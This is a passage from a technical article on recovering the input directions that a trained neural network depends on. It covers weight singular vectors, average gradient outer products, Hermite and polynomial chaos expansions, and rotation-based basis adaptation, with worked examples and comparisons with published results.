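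Exact uniqueness can also be of little use when the coefficients are estimated. For example, replacing two unbiased ReLUs 5 degrees apart, each with output weight 1/2, with one ReLU halfway between them changes the degree-4 tensor by only 0.6% of its size. The estimate would have to be more accurate than that to distinguish two neurons from one. Chen and colleagues instead treat groups of nearly parallel neurons as single neurons, which is enough to predict the output.

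### More directions than inputs

If a layer has more neurons than inputs, its directions are linearly dependent. They usually span the whole input space, so projecting onto the index subspace doesn't reduce the dimension. Rotating the axes can't give every neuron its own coordinate either, because a d-dimensional input space has only d perpendicular axes.

Three unbiased ReLUs with two standard Gaussian inputs are enough to show the problem. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be 120 degrees apart, each with output weight 1. No two of the lines are at right angles, so a rotation can line up an axis with at most one of them. The function is

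f(x) = |x| cos α,

where α is the angle from x to the nearest of the six directions ±w₁, ±w₂ and ±w₃. Since α is at most 30 degrees, f always lies between 0.87|x| and |x|.

The signs of the directions are impossible to recover. The three vectors sum to zero, and max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, so reversing all three leaves f unchanged. Awasthi and colleagues show that for any linearly dependent set of directions, some choice of output weights produces this ambiguity.

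The lines can in principle be recovered from the coefficients, but only from those of degree 6 and above. The coefficients at degrees 2 and 4 are the same in any rotated axes, as if f depended only on |x|. The part of f that depends on where the lines are accounts for 0.14% of its variance at degree 6 and 0.8% across all degrees. A rough estimate of the spectrum would therefore suggest a unit that measures the length of the input and has no directions.

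The uniqueness condition extends to this case. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, for ReLUs with any biases, the coefficients up to degree 2ℓ + 2 determine all the directions up to sign if no two directions are parallel, no output weight is zero, and the ℓ-th powers of the directions are linearly independent. In the example, the three directions are linearly dependent but their squares are linearly independent, so ℓ = 2 and the coefficients up to degree 6 are enough.

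With d inputs, the ℓ-th powers of the directions can be independent only if there are at most C(d + ℓ − 1, ℓ) directions. For a hundred inputs, this limit is 100 when ℓ = 1 and 5,050 when ℓ = 2. Awasthi and colleagues also show that after a small random perturbation of the weights, the method can, with high probability, recover networks with up to 99% of this many directions. But when ℓ = 2 it needs coefficients of degree 6, and there are 1.6 billion of these for a hundred inputs.

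If the directions are known, one can describe the network with the functions h_m(wᵢ·x), using one for each neuron at each degree. This set is overcomplete when it has more functions than an orthonormal basis of the same space. Because the neurons overlap, their separate energies no longer sum to the energy of f. In the example, each neuron alone has energy 0.080 at degree 2, which makes 0.239 for the three, but f has 0.358. The coefficients are no longer simple averages either. To find them, one has to solve a system of linear equations whose matrix contains the functions' inner products, (wᵢ·wⱼ)^m. If these functions are linearly dependent, the system has infinitely many solutions.

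Functions of different directions overlap less at high degrees. Two random directions in a hundred dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.1 in size, and the corresponding functions have inner products of about 0.01 at degree 2 and 0.0001 at degree 4. For a few hundred such directions, the functions h₄(wᵢ·x) are close to orthonormal, although the linear functions wᵢ·x are linearly dependent.

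## Finding the learned directions in a trained network

To expand a network in learned coordinates, one first has to find the learned directions. One can read them from the first layer's weights, compute them from gradients of the output with respect to the input, or infer them from inputs and outputs alone.

### Reading the weights

A network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ with one row of weights per neuron, and the index subspace always lies within the span of these rows. The rows cover even the neurons that gradients and samples can miss because they are active only on rare inputs.

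In a wide layer the span is usually the whole input space, but the singular value decomposition ranks the directions within it. It writes

W₁ = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …,

where the bₖ are orthonormal directions in the input space, the aₖ are orthonormal vectors with one entry per neuron, and the sizes sₖ run from largest to smallest. The bₖ are also the eigenvectors of W₁ᵀW₁, with eigenvalues sₖ². If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, their directions are the natural candidates.

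Random starting weights can hide this pattern. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and each weight starts as an independent random number with variance 1/100. The squared singular values then range from about 4.7 to 17.3 before the network has learned anything. Weight decay, a penalty often used in training, steadily shrinks all weights, so the ones that don't help reduce the error shrink toward zero. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, used weight decay to train ReLU networks of two to five layers on a target that depended on 5 directions in 20 inputs. The first layer's singular values reflected the five directions at every depth, and more clearly with 8,192 training examples than with 2,048.

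But W₁ᵀW₁ includes every neuron, whether or not it affects the output. A neuron with output weight zero contributes as much as a useful one with the same incoming weights. Two neurons with identical incoming weights and biases but opposite output weights also both contribute in full, although their effects on the output cancel. Even the size of a useful neuron's contribution is partly arbitrary. For a ReLU without a bias, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the neuron's contribution to W₁ᵀW₁ by 100.

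In a two-layer network, one can multiply each row of the first-layer weight matrix by its neuron's output weight before taking the singular vectors. This removes unused neurons and the arbitrary scale, but it doesn't remove pairs of neurons that cancel each other, because the singular vectors depend on the squares of the output weights and so ignore their signs. The method doesn't carry over directly to deeper networks, where a neuron has no single output weight.

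### Averaging gradients

Gradients avoid these problems because they depend only on the function. For f(x) = g(w·x), multiplying the gradient ∇f(x) = g′(w·x)w by its own transpose and averaging gives the average gradient outer product,

A = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ] = E[g′(w·x)²] wwᵀ.

The only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is w. For a smooth link function, the eigenvalue E[g′²] is zero only if g is constant.

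Squaring makes this work for even link functions. An even function has opposite slopes at t and −t, so the average gradient is zero for Gaussian inputs, but the squared slopes add up. The table compares A with the degree-1 and degree-2 coefficients, which the simplest methods based on input–output pairs rely on.

| Link function g(t) | g₁ | g₂ | Eigenvalue E[g′²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂(t) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
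| h₃(t) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| max(0, t) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| \|t\| | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |
| sign(t) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The sign function is the exception, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has no slope.

When f depends on several directions, f(x) = g(Lx) and A = Lᵀ E[∇g ∇gᵀ] L. Bruna and Hsu explain why this matrix recovers the whole index subspace under weak conditions. If some direction in the subspace were at right angles to every gradient, f would not change along it, and a smaller subspace would be enough to describe f. The function |u·x| + |v·x| − |p·x| − |q·x| from the previous section has a degree-2 matrix of zero, but its gradient outer product has the eigenvalue 0.59 twice, and the two eigenvectors span the plane of u and v. The eigenvectors need not be the directions that the neurons use, because different sets of directions can span the same subspace.

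### What the eigenvalues measure

The derivative of h_m is √m h_{m−1}, so for Gaussian inputs

E[g′(t)²] = g₁² + 2g₂² + 3g₃² + ….

The eigenvalue is a sum of energies, each multiplied by its degree. Different degrees cannot cancel each other, but high degrees make up a larger share of the eigenvalue than of the variance. In the example with four absolute values, the variance of f is only 0.117, but the two eigenvalues add up to 1.17 because the energy-weighted average degree is about 10.

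Tansley and colleagues give an extreme case:

f(x) = (1/n) cos(n²x₁) + x₂.

For large n, the first term is a tiny, very steep ripple. With n = 10, x₁ uniform between −π and π, and x₂ independent with variance 1, the ripple accounts for 0.5% of the variance of f. But its squared slope averages 50, compared with 1 for x₂, so the top eigenvector lies along the x₁ axis. Measuring slopes over a step longer than the ripple's wavelength would largely remove this effect.

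Small eigenvalues are more informative than large ones. In coordinates along the eigenvectors, the i-th eigenvalue is a sum over all terms, where each term contributes its coefficient's energy times its order in coordinate i. Every term that involves coordinate i has order at least 1 in it, so the eigenvalue is at least the total energy of those terms. For Gaussian inputs, the mean square lost by dropping a set of eigenvectors is therefore at most the sum of their eigenvalues. If f has variance 1 and the dropped eigenvalues sum to 0.02, the remaining directions can explain at least 98% of the variance.

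### Where weights and gradients disagree

The Neural Feature Ansatz is a 2024 conjecture that, after training, W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to some power of A. If this were always true, weights and gradients would give the same directions in the same order. Tansley and colleagues prove it, with the power 1/L, for networks of L linear layers that start out balanced in a precise sense and are trained by following the gradient in infinitely small steps. With weight decay, the layers become balanced over time whatever their starting weights.

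For nonlinear networks, the conjecture can fail even when the fit is perfect. Tansley and colleagues give the example f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants. The smallest network that computes this function has one neuron per input. If both neurons have input weight 1, W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. The gradient matrix has eigenvalues 3/4 along (1, 1) and 1/4 along (1, −1), so no power of it is proportional to the identity. Adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and output weight zero makes the two matrices exactly proportional, so they can agree even when a neuron has no effect on the output.

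Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a relation that must hold once training with weight decay has converged. At that point, the pull of the loss on the weights exactly balances the pull of the decay. Multiplying this balance by W₁ᵀ gives

W₁ᵀW₁ = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ xᵢᵀ,

where n is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the decay, and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the input. In ReLU networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this formula generally matched the weights more closely than A did.

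They also construct a case in which weights and gradients are almost unrelated. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. One in 100,000 inputs has coordinates drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2, and the rest are the point (1, 1, 0, 0). At (1, 1, 0, 0), the gradient is 0.02 in x₁ and x₂ and zero in x₃ and x₄, so A points almost entirely along x₁ + x₂. The trained weights are mostly on x₃ and x₄, and their cosine similarity with A is below 0.068.

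The weights are the better guide here. The common inputs are all identical, so the output varies only on the rare ones, where x₃x₄ accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance. In contrast, A measures how the output would change if the inputs moved, even where the data contain no such movement. This distribution is artificial, but the same mismatch can arise whenever data cluster tightly at a few points.

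### Estimating the gradient matrix

For an ordinary trained network the procedure is short:

1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution.
2. At each one, compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, does this at roughly the computational cost of a few runs of the network.
3. Convert each gradient to whitened coordinates.
4. Average the outer products, and compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
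5. Keep the eigenvectors above a clear gap in the eigenvalues.

Step 3 matters because gradients depend on the units of the inputs. With ZCA whitening z = Σ^(−1/2)x, the gradient with respect to z is Σ^(1/2)∇f, and A becomes Σ^(1/2)AΣ^(1/2). For example, if f(x) = 5|x₁| + |x₂| and the inputs are independent Gaussians with variances 0.01 and 1, the raw eigenvalues are 25 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. After whitening they are 0.25 and 1, so the order reverses. The whitened matrix is the one to use before a Hermite expansion because it measures changes relative to how much the data vary. For the same reason, singular vectors of the weights should come from W₁Σ^(1/2).

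If f depends on exactly one projection, one non-zero gradient gives the direction. If it depends on r projections, r linearly independent gradients give the subspace. A real network also depends weakly on many other directions, so averages over many inputs are necessary.

*Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) warns against the common practice of keeping enough eigenvectors to reach a fixed share of the eigenvalue total, such as 90%. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.001. The first two make up 92% of the total, but 1.0 and 0.9 are so close that sampling errors can easily mix their eigenvectors. A cut after the third is stable. The standard bound on the error in the subspace is proportional to the error in the matrix divided by the gap between the eigenvalues on either side of the cut. The variance bound above instead limits how much of the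 function a given cut can lose.

To estimate the error in practice, *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) recommends the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws N gradients with replacement from the original N and recomputes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors each time. The spread of the results shows how stable the eigenvalues and the subspace are. In one of the paper's examples, taking five times as many gradients narrowed the bootstrap intervals and reduced the error in the subspace.

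### Directions before accurate predictions

A model's gradients can reveal the right directions even when its predictions are poor. Zhu, Davis and colleagues proved this for kernel ridge regression, which is kernel regression with a penalty on large fits, in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (May 2026). The central subspace is another name for the index subspace.

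Each input x consists of d random bits, and the output is h(Ux) plus Gaussian noise, where U has r orthonormal rows and h is a polynomial. The number of directions r and the degree of h stay fixed as d grows. The method fits a kernel regression to n = d^(p+δ) examples, where p is a whole number and δ is between 0 and 1, then computes the average gradient outer product of the fitted function at the training inputs. With that many examples, the regression learns only the part of the target up to degree p. By the theorem, the top r eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product still converge to the central subspace if this low-degree part varies along all r directions, the kernel satisfies mild smoothness conditions, and no single input bit has too much weight in the subspace.

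For directions spread evenly over the inputs, the error in the matrix shrinks roughly like the larger of d^(−δ/2) and d^(−(1−δ)/2). It shrinks fastest at δ = 1/2, where the rate is d^(−1/4), but even then the factor is still 0.32 at d = 100.

Finding the directions can still take far fewer examples than predicting the output accurately. One of Zhu and colleagues' test functions is h₁(w·x) + h₄(w·x). Its degree-1 part contains w, so on the order of d^1.5 examples are enough to find the direction, while accurate prediction takes on the order of d⁴. At d = 100, ignoring constants, those are 1,000 and 100 million examples. In experiments with 100 inputs, the angle to the true subspace became small while the prediction error was still large. Refitting after stretching the inputs along the recovered directions then reduced the error.

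The theorem needs the condition on single inputs because the square of a bit is always 1, so h₂ of a direction along one bit is constant and carries no information about that direction. For a direction with equal weights on s inputs, the theorem requires s to grow faster than d^(1/2 − δ/4). The method also did well in tests that didn't meet this condition, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

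### Input–output pairs alone

Without gradients or weights, one has to correlate the network's outputs with polynomials of its inputs. At degree 1, the average of f(x)x has a squared error of order d/N relative to the signal, so it needs a number of samples proportional to d, as the degree-2 eigenvalue test does. If g₁ and g₂ are both zero, one needs a higher-degree coefficient tensor.

Rearranging such a tensor into a matrix is called tensor unfolding. At degree 4, unfolding with the first two indices (i, j) in the rows and the last two in the columns gives a d² × d² matrix. This matrix equals g₄ times an outer product, and its leading singular vector has the d² entries wᵢwⱼ. Arranging these entries as a d × d matrix gives wwᵀ, whose leading eigenvector is w.

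Odd degrees don't split evenly, so a plain unfolding needs about √d times as many samples as necessary. Joshi and colleagues fix this by multiplying the unfolded matrix by its own transpose and leaving out every product of a sample with itself. The remaining products combine two independent samples, so their errors average to zero, as in the two-halves estimate of the energy.

Their main result is that unfolding is often unnecessary for Gaussian inputs if one uses the length of x. This is surprising, because the length carries no information about w. For a degree-3 signal, the reason is the identity

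E[f(x)(|x|² − d − 2)x] = √6 g₃w.

Input vectors longer than average push the average of f(x)x one way along w, and shorter ones push it the other way, so their contributions cancel. Weighting each term by the input's length prevents this and leaves an ordinary vector to estimate. For f = h₃(w·x) in d = 100 dimensions, the estimate's squared overlap with w is about 0.19 with 1,000 samples and 0.7 with 10,000, compared with 0.01 for a random guess. Once an estimate is reasonably close to w, on the order of d more samples can sharpen it.

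The table gives Joshi and colleagues' rates for an odd generative exponent k of 3 or more, leaving out constants and logarithms. The definition of the generative exponent allows the output to be transformed first.

| Method | Samples | Running time | Samples, d = 100, k = 3 | Time, d = 100, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by input length | d^(k/2) | d^(k/2 + 1) | 1,000 | 10⁵ |
| Tensor unfolding, direction only | d^(k/2) | d^(k + 1/2) | 1,000 | 10⁷ |
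| Online gradient descent, direction only | d^(k − 1) | d^k | 10,000 | 10⁶ |

Normalising every input to length 1, a common step in practice, rules out the first row. One then has to choose between using fewer samples and using less time. Gaussian inputs that keep their original lengths don't force this choice, but other rotationally symmetric distributions can. Joshi and colleagues construct one for which unfolding at degree 10 takes about d⁵ samples and d¹⁰ time, while unfolding at degree 4 takes about d⁶ samples and d⁸ time. No known method achieves both d⁵ samples and d⁸ time for this distribution.

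When there are several directions, it can help to find them in stages. Diakonikolas and colleagues group inputs that have nearly the same projection onto the directions found so far, then compute low-degree averages within each group. Take f(x) = u·x + (u·x)(v·x)(s·x), with orthonormal u, v and s. The degree-1 average gives u. Among inputs with u·x close to 1, the function is close to 1 + (v·x)(s·x), so a degree-2 matrix gives the other two directions without the degree-3 tensor and its million entries. For multiclass linear classifiers and intersections of half-spaces, averages of degree 2 or less are enough at every stage.

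### The information exponent

The information exponent of a link function is the lowest degree above zero at which it has a non-zero coefficient. Damian and colleagues give it as 1 for the ReLU, 2 for t² and |t|, and 3 for t³ − 3t. The exponent determines how hard it is to learn the direction by online gradient descent, which adjusts a guess ŵ after each example and never reuses an example.

Suppose the learner knows g and measures the match between g(ŵ·x) and g(w·x) by their average product. If α = ŵ·w is the overlap, this average is

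g₀² + g₁²α + g₂²α² + g₃²α³ + ….

A random guess in d dimensions has an overlap α of about 1/√d, so the first non-zero term above degree 0 dominates. With information exponent k, the slope with respect to α is proportional to α^(k−1), or about d^(−(k−1)/2) at the start. For k = 1, the slope doesn't depend on α. For k = 3 and d = 100, the initial slope is about a hundredth of what it would be near the solution.

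The gradient from one example also contains noise in all d coordinates, with a squared length of about d. Damian and colleagues show that with the best step size, one example raises the overlap by about α^(2k−3)/d. Doubling the overlap from its starting value of 1/√d takes on the order of d^(k−1) examples. At d = 100, this is roughly 10,000 examples for k = 3 and a million for k = 4. Training uses most of them while the guess is still barely better than random.

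Damian and colleagues reduce the number to about d^(k/2) by averaging the loss over directions at a wide angle from the current guess, about 72 degrees when d = 100. This averaging strengthens the signal relative to the noise while the overlap is small.

The information exponent may limit training in practice less than these figures imply. Bruna and Hsu describe results in which a network takes a second gradient step on the same examples. The second step depends nonlinearly on the output, which has the same effect as transforming the output and can lower the exponent. Since networks usually train on the same data many times, the generative exponent is probably the better guide to what they can learn.

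### Querying a trained network

The difficulty described by the information exponent applies to learning from random examples. Someone who already has the trained network can choose the inputs, repeat them with tiny changes, and get outputs without noise. For h₃(w·x) with 100 input coordinates, online gradient descent needs on the order of 10,000 examples to learn w. With the trained network, backpropagation gives w exactly from one gradient at almost any input. Without backpropagation, the same gradient can be estimated accurately from 101 runs of the network, one at x and one after a small change to each coordinate. Neither method uses the link function's Hermite coefficients.

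We can't estimate gradients by comparing nearby samples of random data in a hundred dimensions, because two samples are almost never close together. Bruna and Hsu note that this method can require a number of samples exponential in the dimension d.

Queries also help with sign(w·x + b), whose gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it is undefined. Given one input with output +1 and another with output −1, repeatedly halving the segment between them locates a point on the boundary, where the output changes. Different starting pairs give different boundary points, and d of these in general position determine the hyperplane, and hence w up to sign.

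*Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023) proves that queries help even when the function only roughly resembles a half-space, sign(w·x + b). The task is to find a half-space nearly as accurate as the best one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this is harder with random examples than with queries by more than any polynomial factor.

Even with queries, inputs must be sampled sensibly. A ReLU with bias −3 is active for only 0.13% of Gaussian inputs, so about a quarter of the time, a sample of 1,000 random gradients will contain no trace of it. One could search for inputs that activate it, but inputs far from the data may reveal directions that never matter in use. It is best to average over the input distribution and then check the first-layer weights for neurons that the sample never activated.

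### Signs of failure

**No gap between eigenvalues.** If the eigenvalues fall gradually, the function may depend on many directions to different degrees, in which case no single number of directions is correct. One can still use the variance bound to choose a number, but the last few directions will probably be unstable. Steep ripples in the function can also fill in a gap. Measuring slopes over longer steps should restore it.

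To check whether the directions depend on the sample, we can split the sample into two halves and find r directions from each. Let P₁ and P₂ be the orthogonal projections onto the two resulting subspaces, and let d be the input dimension. The trace of P₁P₂ divided by r is 1 if the subspaces agree and about r/d if they are unrelated, which is 0.03 for three directions in a 100-dimensional input space. When eigenvalues within the subspace are close together, individual eigenvectors can differ a lot between the halves even though the subspaces nearly agree and this ratio stays near 1.

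**Large gradients in rare regions.** If the ReLU with bias −3 has an output weight of 50, its true eigenvalue is 2,500 × 0.00135 ≈ 3.4. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, however, the estimate is 0 if no inputs activate the ReLU, 2.5 if one does, and 5 or more if at least two do. A warning sign is a handful of inputs supplying most of the trace of A. Rescaling every gradient to length 1 limits their influence, and for an exact multi-index function the rescaled gradients still lie in the index subspace. Rescaling would not have helped in Boix-Adsera and colleagues' example, where the misleading gradients came from the common inputs.

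**Saturated outputs.** A classifier's probability output often comes from a sigmoid, a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Its slope at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. Since A squares the slopes, one input at p = 0.5 can outweigh a million at p = 0.9999. Differentiating the score that goes into the sigmoid avoids this problem, because the score depends on the same directions and doesn't flatten. If only the final label is available, every computed gradient is zero, and the alternatives are to search for the decision boundary or go back to correlating outputs with polynomials.

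## Rotating the basis and expanding again

Once gradients, weights or samples have supplied r orthonormal directions, they can serve as the first r axes. Let U be the r × d matrix with these directions as its rows, and let x be the whitened input. The new coefficients are averages of the same kind as before,

c̃_β = E[f(x) H_β(Ux)],

except that β now lists r orders instead of d. The network's outputs f(x) stay the same, so one can reuse them and only has to evaluate the polynomials at new points.

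In the example h₂(w·x) with a hundred weights of 0.1, using the exact direction as the first axis replaces 5,050 coefficients with a single coefficient of 1. An estimated direction ŵ does a little worse. If its squared overlap with w is 0.90, as in the more careful calculation for 2,500 samples, then w = √0.9 ŵ + √0.1 s, where s has length 1 and is at right angles to ŵ. By the two-input formulas, h₂(ŵ·x) has 81% of the energy, the product (ŵ·x)(s·x) has 18%, and h₂(s·x) has 1%. In the full set of rotated axes, the 18% appears as small coefficients on the products of the first coordinate with the other 99. Each of these coefficients is proportional to one entry of s, so together they give the direction in which to turn the first axis, and a second rotation can improve on the first.

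### Polynomial chaos and basis adaptation

Engineers have worked on this problem for years using polynomial chaos expansions, which are series of orthonormal polynomials in random inputs. The term goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and is unrelated to chaotic dynamics. The inputs are typically uncertain quantities, such as the stiffness of a material, and f is the result of a slow simulation, so engineers want an accurate expansion from few runs.

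Basis adaptation rotates Gaussian inputs so that the function f depends mostly on a few coordinates. Zeng and Ghanem (2022), in *Projection pursuit adaptation on polynomial chaos expansions*, describe the classical version. It first fits a linear expansion and uses the vector of its coefficients as the first axis. The original inputs, ranked by the size of their linear coefficients, supply the other axes, and the Gram–Schmidt process makes all the axes orthogonal. One then expands f in the first coordinate, then the first two, and so on, until adding another coordinate barely changes the result.

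This works well when the linear part points along the main direction. For h₂(w·x), all the linear coefficients are zero, so sampling error would determine the first axis.

### Fit, rotate, repeat

Yang, Lei and colleagues (2015), in *Enhancing Sparsity of Hermite Polynomial Expansions by Iterative Rotations*, use coefficients of every degree to choose the axes. They have fewer runs than unknown coefficients, so infinitely many expansions fit the data. Compressive sensing picks one with few large coefficients, usually by minimising the sum of their absolute values. It fails when a learned direction spreads its energy over the whole basis, but a rotation can undo the spread. The algorithm is:

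1. Fit a sparse expansion to the samples.
2. Compute the average gradient outer product A of the fitted expansion.
3. Rotate the axes to the eigenvectors of A.
4. Fit a new expansion to the same outputs in the rotated coordinates, and return to step 2.

Step 2 needs no further averaging, because the entries of A follow directly from the coefficients:

A_ij = Σ_β √((β_i + 1)(β_j + 1)) · c_{β+e_i} · c_{β+e_j},

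where β + e_i is β with the order of input i raised by one. For h₂((x₁ + x₂)/√2), the coefficients 1/2, 1/2 and 1/√2 make all four entries of A equal to 1. The eigenvalues are 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so one rotation is enough.

The algorithm takes several rounds when the coefficients are inaccurate. It stops when a new rotation does little more than reorder the axes. Yang and colleagues measure this by adding up the absolute values of the rotation matrix's entries. The sum is d for a pure reordering and larger for any other rotation, and they stop when it is within 10–20% of d. Three rounds were enough in most of their tests, though they have no proof that the algorithm converges.

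The method was tested on five problems. The table also refers to reweighting, a standard refinement that repeats the sparse fit with a smaller penalty on coefficients that were large the first time.

| Function | Inputs | Terms | Runs in a typical fit | Effect of rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic in the sum of the inputs | 12 | 455 | 180 | error near 100% without it, much lower with it |
| Random coefficients of decreasing size | 12 | 455 | 180 | lower error, fewer coefficients above 0.01 |
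| Diffusion through a random material | 15 | 816 | 240 | lower error, about as good as reweighting |
| Korteweg–de Vries wave equation | 10 | 1,001 | 120 | less than reweighting, but best when combined with it |
| Linear and quadratic terms in two weighted sums | 100 | 5,151 | 1,200 | lower error |

The first function is S + 0.25S² + 0.025S³, where S is the sum of the 12 inputs. In the input coordinates, all 455 coefficients are non-zero. With S/√12 as one of the axes, only four are non-zero, with values 3, 6.58, 4.24 and 2.55 for degrees 0 to 3. Without rotation, the error was close to 100% of the function's root mean square even with more than 180 runs, whereas always predicting the mean would have given 94%. The first fit was therefore useless for prediction, but its gradients were good enough to start the rotations. Zhu and colleagues' theorem describes a similar effect in kernel regression.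 The error kept falling noticeably up to the sixth round.

Multiplying out a rotated expansion also gives more accurate coefficients in the original axes than fitting them directly. For the wave equation, Yang and colleagues accurately recovered the original coefficients above 0.001 this way, while the direct sparse fit was much less accurate. In the example with a hundred equal weights, estimating the 5,050 coefficients directly from 2,500 samples gives a total squared error of about 2. Computing them from ŵ and its one coefficient reduces the error to about 0.19.

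Rotation can't help if the function looks the same along every axis. Yang and colleagues give the example x₁² + … + x_d², whose gradient matrix is 4 times the identity. A milder version of the problem occurs within a learned plane. For the product (u·x)(v·x) from the section on several directions, A has equal eigenvalues along u and v, so A determines the plane they span but not the axes within it.

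To settle such cases, one can look for the rotation that minimizes the sum of the absolute coefficients. Yang, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Enhancing Sparsity of Generalized Polynomial Chaos Expansions*, state the whole problem this way but consider it too hard to solve directly in high dimensions. In a plane, there is only one angle to vary. Here the sum is 1 for u and v and 1.41 for the diagonals p and q, so minimizing it selects u and v even if the network's weights use p and q.

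### Learning the axes and the function together

Projection pursuit adaptation, Zeng and Ghanem's method, adjusts the directions and the expansion in turn. It starts with a guess for one direction and fits a one-variable expansion by least squares. It then holds the expansion fixed and improves the direction with a weighted regression that gives most weight to samples where the fitted function is steep. It repeats these two steps until both the direction and the expansion settle, then adds a second direction at right angles to the first and fits a new expansion in two variables. It keeps adding directions until another one no longer reduces the error much.

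The method extends projection pursuit regression, which adds up a separate one-variable function for each projection and so has no terms that combine projections. Zeng and Ghanem compared the two methods on water flow through a borehole and on the peak acceleration of a part inside a space structure after an impact. They also compared the number of runs the method needs with the numbers needed by classical basis adaptation and by an accelerated version that updates the axes as it adds coordinates.

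| | Borehole | Space structure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 7 | 24 |
| Directions kept | 4 | 4 |
| Terms up to degree 3, all inputs | 120 | 2,925 |
| Terms up to degree 3, kept directions | 35 | 35 |
| Runs, projection pursuit adaptation | 150 | 1,100 |
| Runs, classical basis adaptation | 995 | 2,780 |
| Runs, accelerated basis adaptation | 308 | 1,757 |
| Error in output distribution, projection pursuit adaptation | 1.9% | 1.9% |
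| Error in output distribution, projection pursuit regression | 7.7% | 11.2% |
| Prediction error on fresh inputs, projection pursuit adaptation | 2.0% | 3.1% |

The reference distribution for the borehole came from 100,000 direct runs, but the one for the space structure came from accelerated basis adaptation, so the 1.9% there measures agreement between two approximations. The prediction errors are better evidence because they compare the expansion with new runs of the simulation. The method also works with any random sample, while the two versions of basis adaptation ran the simulation at specially chosen points. One can therefore reuse the same runs for several outputs.

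Follain and Bach favour few directions during fitting by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty that depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix like A, with extra weight on high degrees. In its simplest form, the penalty is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues, which favours concentration. For example, eigenvalues of 2 and 0 give a penalty of 1.41, while eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 2.

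For comparison, the paper also gives a penalty that favours functions of few inputs, using the matrix's diagonal entries instead of its eigenvalues. Without the extra weight on high degrees, h₂(w·x) with a hundred equal weights has a diagonal penalty of 14.1, from a hundred entries of 0.02, but an eigenvalue penalty of only 1.41, from a single non-zero eigenvalue of 2. The eigenvalue penalty is the same in any rotated axes, so it doesn't favour the input coordinates.

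The fit alternates between two steps. The first holds the function fixed and takes the eigenvectors as axes and the eigenvalues as their weights. The second holds the axes fixed and refits the function, penalizing terms more heavily if they involve axes of low weight. At the end, the method drops axes whose weight is below a threshold, so the number of directions doesn't have to be known in advance. In practice, Follain and Bach use an exponent below 1/2, which pushes small eigenvalues towards zero more strongly but means the algorithm may stop at a local minimum.

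Follain and Bach prove a bound on how far the fitted function's expected loss can exceed the best possible. For Gaussian inputs and polynomials up to a fixed degree, the bound shrinks like √(N/n), where n is the number of samples and N is the number of terms in the full fixed basis. For a hundred inputs and degree 2, N is 5,151 even if the function depends on only one direction. They acknowledge that the method still depends strongly on dimension. With a trained network, getting the directions from gradients first is usually simpler.

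### When the inputs are not Gaussian

Rotation is free for standard Gaussian inputs because their density depends only on the length of x, so the same Hermite polynomials remain orthonormal.

Two inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1 behave differently. They fill a square, which stands on one corner after a 45-degree rotation. When u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 takes its largest value, v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 must be zero, so u and v are uncorrelated but not independent. After rescaling both to variance 1, E[u²v²] is 0.4 instead of the 1 that independence would give, so products of one-variable polynomials in u and v are no longer orthonormal.

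In 2018, Yang and colleagues measured the effect with Legendre polynomials, which are orthonormal for uniform inputs, and Chebyshev polynomials, which suit inputs that cluster near −1 and 1. They took all 455 polynomials up to degree 3 in 12 inputs and rotated the first axis onto the sum of the inputs. Mutual coherence treats the values of each polynomial on the samples as a vector and takes the largest absolute cosine between any two of these vectors. A coherence of 0 means that no two polynomials overlap, and 1 means that the data can't distinguish some pair. These are the averages over 50 sets of 180 samples:

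| Polynomials | Coherence before rotation | Coherence after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Legendre | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Chebyshev | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Hermite | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The values of 0.15 look too low for 180 samples, since chance alone should raise the largest of 103,285 overlaps to about 0.33. But the values after rotation are close to the calculated ones. Along the sum of the 12 inputs, the degree-1 and degree-3 polynomials have an exact overlap of 0.44 for Legendre and 0.53 for Chebyshev. More samples can't remove this overlap. The Hermite coherence is entirely sampling error, so it goes to zero as the sample grows.

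Rotation still helped in most tests with Legendre polynomials. With Chebyshev polynomials it hardly helped on the diffusion problem, and on the wave equation with fewer than about 120 runs, rotation alone did worse than the standard fit. Yang and colleagues also report, without giving the data, that the method failed in some cases with Laguerre polynomials even though the function had few directions. Laguerre polynomials are meant for inputs that are never negative, such as waiting times, but a difference of two such inputs can be negative. As a rule of thumb, Yang and colleagues expect the method to work when the input density is roughly the same in all directions from the origin.

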